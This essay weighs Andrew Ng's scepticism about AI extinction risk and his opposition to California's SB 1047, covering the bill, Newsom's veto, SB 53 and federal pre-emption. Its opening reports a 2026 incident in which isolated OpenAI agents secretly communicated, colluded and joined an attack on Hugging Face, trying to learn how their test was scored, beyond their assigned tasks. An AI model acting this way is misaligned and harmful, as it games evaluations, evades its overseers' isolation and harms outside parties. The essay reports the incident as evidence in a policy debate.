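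The 2026 hacking operation is better evidence than anything available in 2023. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how a test they were taking was scored, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

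This damages Ng's argument for the first step, because the agents knew what people wanted and did something else. It also weakens his argument for the second, because he was counting on AI systems to raise the alarm about one another, and here hundreds of them co-operated. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also report in *AISN #81* that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

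The incident is still far from evidence for extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they were also trying to hurt anyone or to keep control of anything afterwards. Outside investigators were at OpenAI's offices within three weeks. The incident has no bearing on the third step, since breaking into a company's computers is much easier than killing eight billion people. It is a reason to raise Ng's first two figures, perhaps by a lot, and to leave the third about where it was.

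### Do incentives explain the warnings?

Hinton replied on X to Ng's charge against the big companies at the end of October 2023. He wrote that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory, because he had left to speak freely about the existential threat. He was still warning of that threat in September 2026, and Zeteo reported that he had told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

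Hinton's reply is effective against the claim that big companies invented the warnings. It is less effective against what Ng wrote in The Batch, where he accepted that some people who warn of extinction are sincere.

Bengio does not fit the theory well either. He asked for companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they finish training them, which would burden the firms Ng accuses, and he later supported SB 1047. He told the senators that he would like to be convinced there is nothing to worry about, and he had published a collection of the arguments for that view with his reasons for rejecting them. Ng's 2024 account of people who are praised for a mild warning and then feel bound to give stronger ones could still apply to a professor, but it could also apply to nearly anyone with a well-known opinion, including Ng.

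The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Ng in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. But Russell's slides quote Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 worrying about machines that outthink us, and there was hardly an AI industry then to impose the story.

Jacob Coxon's resignation, which set off the September 2026 wave of alarm, is a harder case. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this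 down in public. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. If they are right, companies have been understating their fears, which is the opposite of what Ng alleges.

Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reported that he had not worked there long enough for the shares to vest, so he gave up less than it sounded. Either way, he does not profit if his warning makes Anthropic look more valuable.

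There is also little sign of a campaign. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that many similar warnings had failed to catch on, and Lambert thinks Coxon did not foresee what followed. Constantin found imitation rather than coordination, but only among the tech workers who turned the format of Coxon's post into a joke, and did not investigate what AI companies were planning. The calls for a slowdown from AI companies' chief executives, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, fit Ng's account more easily, because rules that only rich companies can afford would protect the leading companies. But a real slowdown would also cost those companies a great deal.

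Marcus has the most sensible view. He accepts that the staff believe what they say, but thinks ten years of such talk have made the companies richer because investors hear that the technology is powerful. Ng could therefore be right that the companies benefit but wrong about the staff's motives.

In any case, motives only affect how much a warning is worth as testimony. What matters is the following ratio, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

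P(warning | the danger is real) ÷ P(warning | the danger is not real)

If a company would gain from a warning whether or not the danger is real, it is about equally likely to give one either way, so the warning should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. A warning from someone who loses by giving it is stronger evidence, mainly because it is probably sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

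By the same test, Ng's confidence is weak evidence, because his business interests would give him a reason to play down the danger whether or not it was real. Russell makes a similar charge against AI researchers in general in his slides, which list fear of losing funding among their bad reasons for ignoring the risk.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest sceptical case close to Ng's in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their argument relies on the history of technology and needs no theory about anyone's motives. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the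 internet as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. A model may improve in months while hospitals and banks take years to change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

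Ng shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He also compares AI to electricity, and when he objected in August 2026 to the story of AI as "a separate species", he used a phrase that appears in their opening paragraph. But Ng relies mainly on trained models behaving well, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the people and organisations around the model, so a badly behaved model weakens their case less than his. Unlike Ng, they decline to give probabilities, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand failures of any kind.

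Narayanan and Kapoor's case has a weak point that Ng's does not. Slow adoption protects the public from products, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an experiment inside OpenAI, and nobody had adopted them as a product. Coxon's fear also concerns events inside the laboratories, where AI could help build more capable AI long before a hospital or a bank has bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such sudden jumps in ability, and they say they have not tried to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than it was in 2025.

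## Ng's opposition to California's SB 1047

Throughout 2024, Ng relied on a principle he credits to Narayanan and Kapoor, that safety is a property of AI applications and not of the models inside them. People who accept this principle tend to favour regulating particular uses of AI, such as medical devices. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 was an attempt to regulate the models themselves, by placing duties on developers who had spent a great deal of money and computing power on training them.

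### What the final bill required

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in late August 2024, after months of amendments. The final text covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

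The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

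The bill could be worth passing even if Ng was entirely right to reject the risk of human extinction from AI, since he himself had called the use of AI for bioweapons a risk that deserved more study.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms that might result if others modified the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer chose the tests and safeguards itself. It had to publish the protocol with any secrets blacked out, and the attorney general could ask for the full version.

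Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add appropriate safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a model acting without a user's request in a way that made critical harm more likely.

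The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation, or $10 million and $30 million if that computing cost $100 million. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls this limit, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant amendment, and reports that the attorney general could no longer sue over careless practices before harm was imminent. The bill's text seems to restrict the attorney general slightly less, because it lists injunctions separately and without this condition.

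The developer's central duty was to take "reasonable care", a standard American courts have long used in negligence cases. The judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for it in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. It is worth $5 million on average, so a careful developer should pay $1 million for it but need not pay $20 million. Courts apply the idea more loosely than this, and the bill had its own list of relevant factors, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its rivals. But on any version of the standard, a developer that had taken sensible precautions would not be at fault merely because a catastrophe happened anyway.

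### Ng's case for regulating applications

Ng's main article against the bill, TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), came out on August 29, the day after the Assembly vote. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will ever use its product in a bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), an earlier letter in The Batch, he predicted that if the law held motor makers liable for such uses, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs.

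Ng had used the same comparison in his 2023 Senate statement to attack a White House executive order that relied on the amount of computation used in training. He admitted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But he said either could power a bioweapons lab or steer a nuclear weapon, and that small models, like large ones, can give bad medical advice. He concluded that size is a flawed measure of a model's risk, as horsepower is of a motor's.

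He also thought the bill would hurt open models. Companies would need "armies of lawyers" to interpret its requirements, and many open-source contributors have no revenue to pay for them. Academic researchers use open models to find safety problems in leading systems, so Ng thought fewer open releases would make AI less safe as well as less competitive. As in his wider argument about incentives, he accused some makers of closed models of lobbying for rules that would cripple free competitors.

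Ng does want some regulation. He told the senators that medical devices and self-driving cars should be safe and that lending software should not discriminate. He proposed that rules grow stricter with an application's reach, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford the paperwork. He also wanted government agencies, academics and journalists to have access to data from the largest platforms. His example was YouTube, where for years even employees were not broadly aware that the recommendation system was amplifying hateful content.

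He also recommended more money for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to make proper Fermi estimates of catastrophic risks. In a mid-2024 letter in The Batch issue *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, he also called for a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI-generated content and more investment in safety research.

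### The supporters' case

Wiener presented the bill as modest. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law promises the large AI companies had already made. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also supported it. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it created no licensing regime.

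Bengio (2024) argued in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, that companies should not "grade their own homework" when drug and aircraft makers may not. This is slightly inconsistent with his praise for the bill's letting developers assess their own risks. The yearly audits partly resolve the inconsistency, since an outsider would at least have checked whether companies kept their promises.

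Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but not in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody can recall a model once it is public. He wanted much more capable models to be assessed before release.

Brookings adds that AI developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, so the bill largely spelled out what that meant for the biggest models. If so, it would have burdened developers less than Ng feared, though some of its benefit would also have been smaller. Its main additions would have been the published protocols, audits and incident reports.

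### Did the bill demand a guarantee?

Much of Ng's argument in TIME depends on the word "guarantee", though he did not write outright that the bill required one. He wrote that liability for other people's misuse would put a motor maker in "an impossible situation". That is an objection to SB 1047 only if the bill did something similar, and it did not. The version before the legislature that week required reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks.

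Even the weaker claim about earlier drafts is wrong. Before August the standard was "reasonable assurance", and Brookings quotes the bill's statement that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings does not name Ng, but it lists the supposed guarantee among four common misrepresentations and thinks this misrepresentation probably helped to get the stricter standard removed. Marcus had already made a similar argument in reply to Ng's motor letter, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. He wrote that the draft at the time required developers either to state that they did not expect a hazardous capability or to do their best to reduce the risk. He asked why AI companies should be excused for half a billion dollars of damage when no other industry is.

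Ng's other claims were more accurate. In mid-2024 he warned that developers would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which the bill then required. He was more careful than the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Perjury requires a deliberate lie, and Ng noted that taking expert advice would help developers show they had not lied. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, as he acknowledged in TIME.

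He also warned that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could lower the fine-tuning threshold at will and force small teams to hire auditors. The amendments abolished the division and added the $10 million minimum. Ng understated the result in TIME, writing that the dollar thresholds exempted smaller developers from "some of the bill's requirements", when those developers were exempt from all of its duties on developers.

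The motor comparison did fit an early draft of the bill. According to Brookings, under the May version, liability would never pass to someone who altered another company's model, no matter how much they changed it. The final bill fixed this for expensive modifications. But a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million still counted as a derivative of the original, so the original developer had to plan for it.

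Ng was partly right about open models. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off a model on other people's computers. The final text applied the requirement only to copies the developer controlled. But Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous model openly. Only the richest developers would have faced this problem directly, though it could also have affected anyone who builds on their free models.

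Ng's complaint about vagueness is also fair. Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries, but hardly any precedents concern frontier AI, and Brookings accepts that methods for testing what such models can do were still immature. Ng worried that a jury might judge a developer years later by standards nobody held when the model was released. The bill's factors would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it.

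The positions companies took on SB 1047 give little support to the accusation against closed developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, opposed the bill alongside Meta, which releases open ones. Anthropic is a better example for Ng, since it concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the amendment it obtained weakened the bill. Ng had his own interest in the bill because he sat on the board of Amazon, whose cloud business would almost certainly have had to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. TIME's note about him lists his companies and his Stanford post but omits the Amazon board seat.

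### Testing the motor comparison

The comparison works well when a stranger misuses a model in a way its developer couldn't foresee or easily prevent. It would be unfair to blame the developer of a general writing tool for every fraudulent letter someone uses it to write, and the law already punishes fraud.

Ng's distinction between technology and its applications works less well when the model itself does the harm. In his Senate statement, Ng classed an AI system still being tested in a company's data center as technology, because it has no users yet. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule about medical devices or social media would not have applied to them. Unlike a motor, they could act on their own outside the company. Wiener's bill did cover this kind of behaviour, although the attack probably fell far short of its $500 million damage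 threshold.

A developer can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas no engineer can build a motor that stops working when somebody puts it in a bomb. That single change to the model protects against thousands of possible misusers. Ng replied that such safeguards are unreliable, since people can trick closed models and fine-tune open ones. He is right, but reasonable care does not require a perfect safeguard. And if safeguards fail soon after an open release, the decision to release the model matters more, because it is the developer's last chance to act. Ng himself suggested keeping secret biological procedures out of training data, which is a precaution taken on the model, though he did not propose making it law.

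Governments also regulate some general-purpose products when a few of their uses are destructive enough. Ammonium nitrate is mostly a fertiliser, but many countries restrict its sale because it can also be used to make bombs.

Ng's point about horsepower is stronger. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, and newer small models often match older large ones. But SB 1047 used it only to decide who had to run tests, and the results then determined what safeguards were appropriate. A model's ability matters a great deal for the harms in the bill, because a model too weak to write working attack code will not bring down a power grid, whoever uses it.

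### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. He wrote that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

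The objection about settings is nearly Ng's own. The objection about size starts from the same premise as the horsepower comparison but has an implication Ng would not want, since a law that addressed small dangerous models might have to cover many more developers. Newsom did not mention open models. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve.

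Ng celebrated Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in his letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), which begins "We won!" He quoted Newsom's remarks about the need for evidence but left out the passages about catastrophe. He also dismissed laws based on "science fiction narratives" of superintelligence, a view that appears nowhere in the veto message. Newsom rejected this bill but did not reject the idea of regulating frontier models.

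### SB 53

Newsom then set up a working group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

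| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
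| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |

An unsigned comment on SB 53 and California's other new AI laws appeared in Ng's newsletter, in *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* (2025). It described the laws as better than SB 1047 but objected that some still put the burden on models instead of applications, and that it makes no sense to burden a model even with disclosure requirements. This is in tension with Ng's letter after the veto, in which he recommended "increasing transparency of AI models". SB 53 is mostly a transparency law, and its heaviest duties fall on large companies, as he had proposed in 2023. The remaining disagreement is about whether disclosure should depend on what a model can do or on how many people use a product.

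The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses both approaches. It bans some uses of AI and puts strict rules on others, such as medical devices and recruitment software. It also regulates general-purpose models directly, with extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In 2023 Ng credited the act with trying to match its rules to the degree of risk, and he later welcomed the EU's decision to relax some of them.

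### Federal pre-emption

Ng has also tried to stop states from passing such laws at all. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a larger bill. Ng wrote in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) that he was disappointed. He argued that lobbyists are most likely to win bad laws while a technology is new and poorly understood, so regulators need time to learn. He conceded that ten years may have been too long and suggested that two might have had a better chance. That seems optimistic, since a five-year compromise had already failed.

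President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. The order led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, but it does not itself cancel any of them, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law to override state limits on AI development while leaving states their powers over zoning and general consumer protection. Ng supported this in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, because one state's bad law could hold back development in all fifty.

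Other powerful people share his preference for regulating uses. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers to regulate products. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train large models, so it too would gain from lighter rules on training.

Ng's position softened a little in 2026. He opposed the government's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the Commerce Department lifted in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) he called a new executive order on frontier models "a reasonable compromise". The order strengthened cyber defences and invited developers to share their models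 with the government voluntarily. Ng wrote that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk", because Mythos had become very good at finding flaws in software and attackers might exploit them before defenders could repair them.

That admission weakens his case for the moratorium. A two-year ban on state laws starting in July 2025 would have lasted until mid-2027, well after a risk he considers real had arrived. Ng can answer that the federal government dealt with the risk, and that he would still prefer no regulation to too much. He compared AI rules to the laws in many US states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money.
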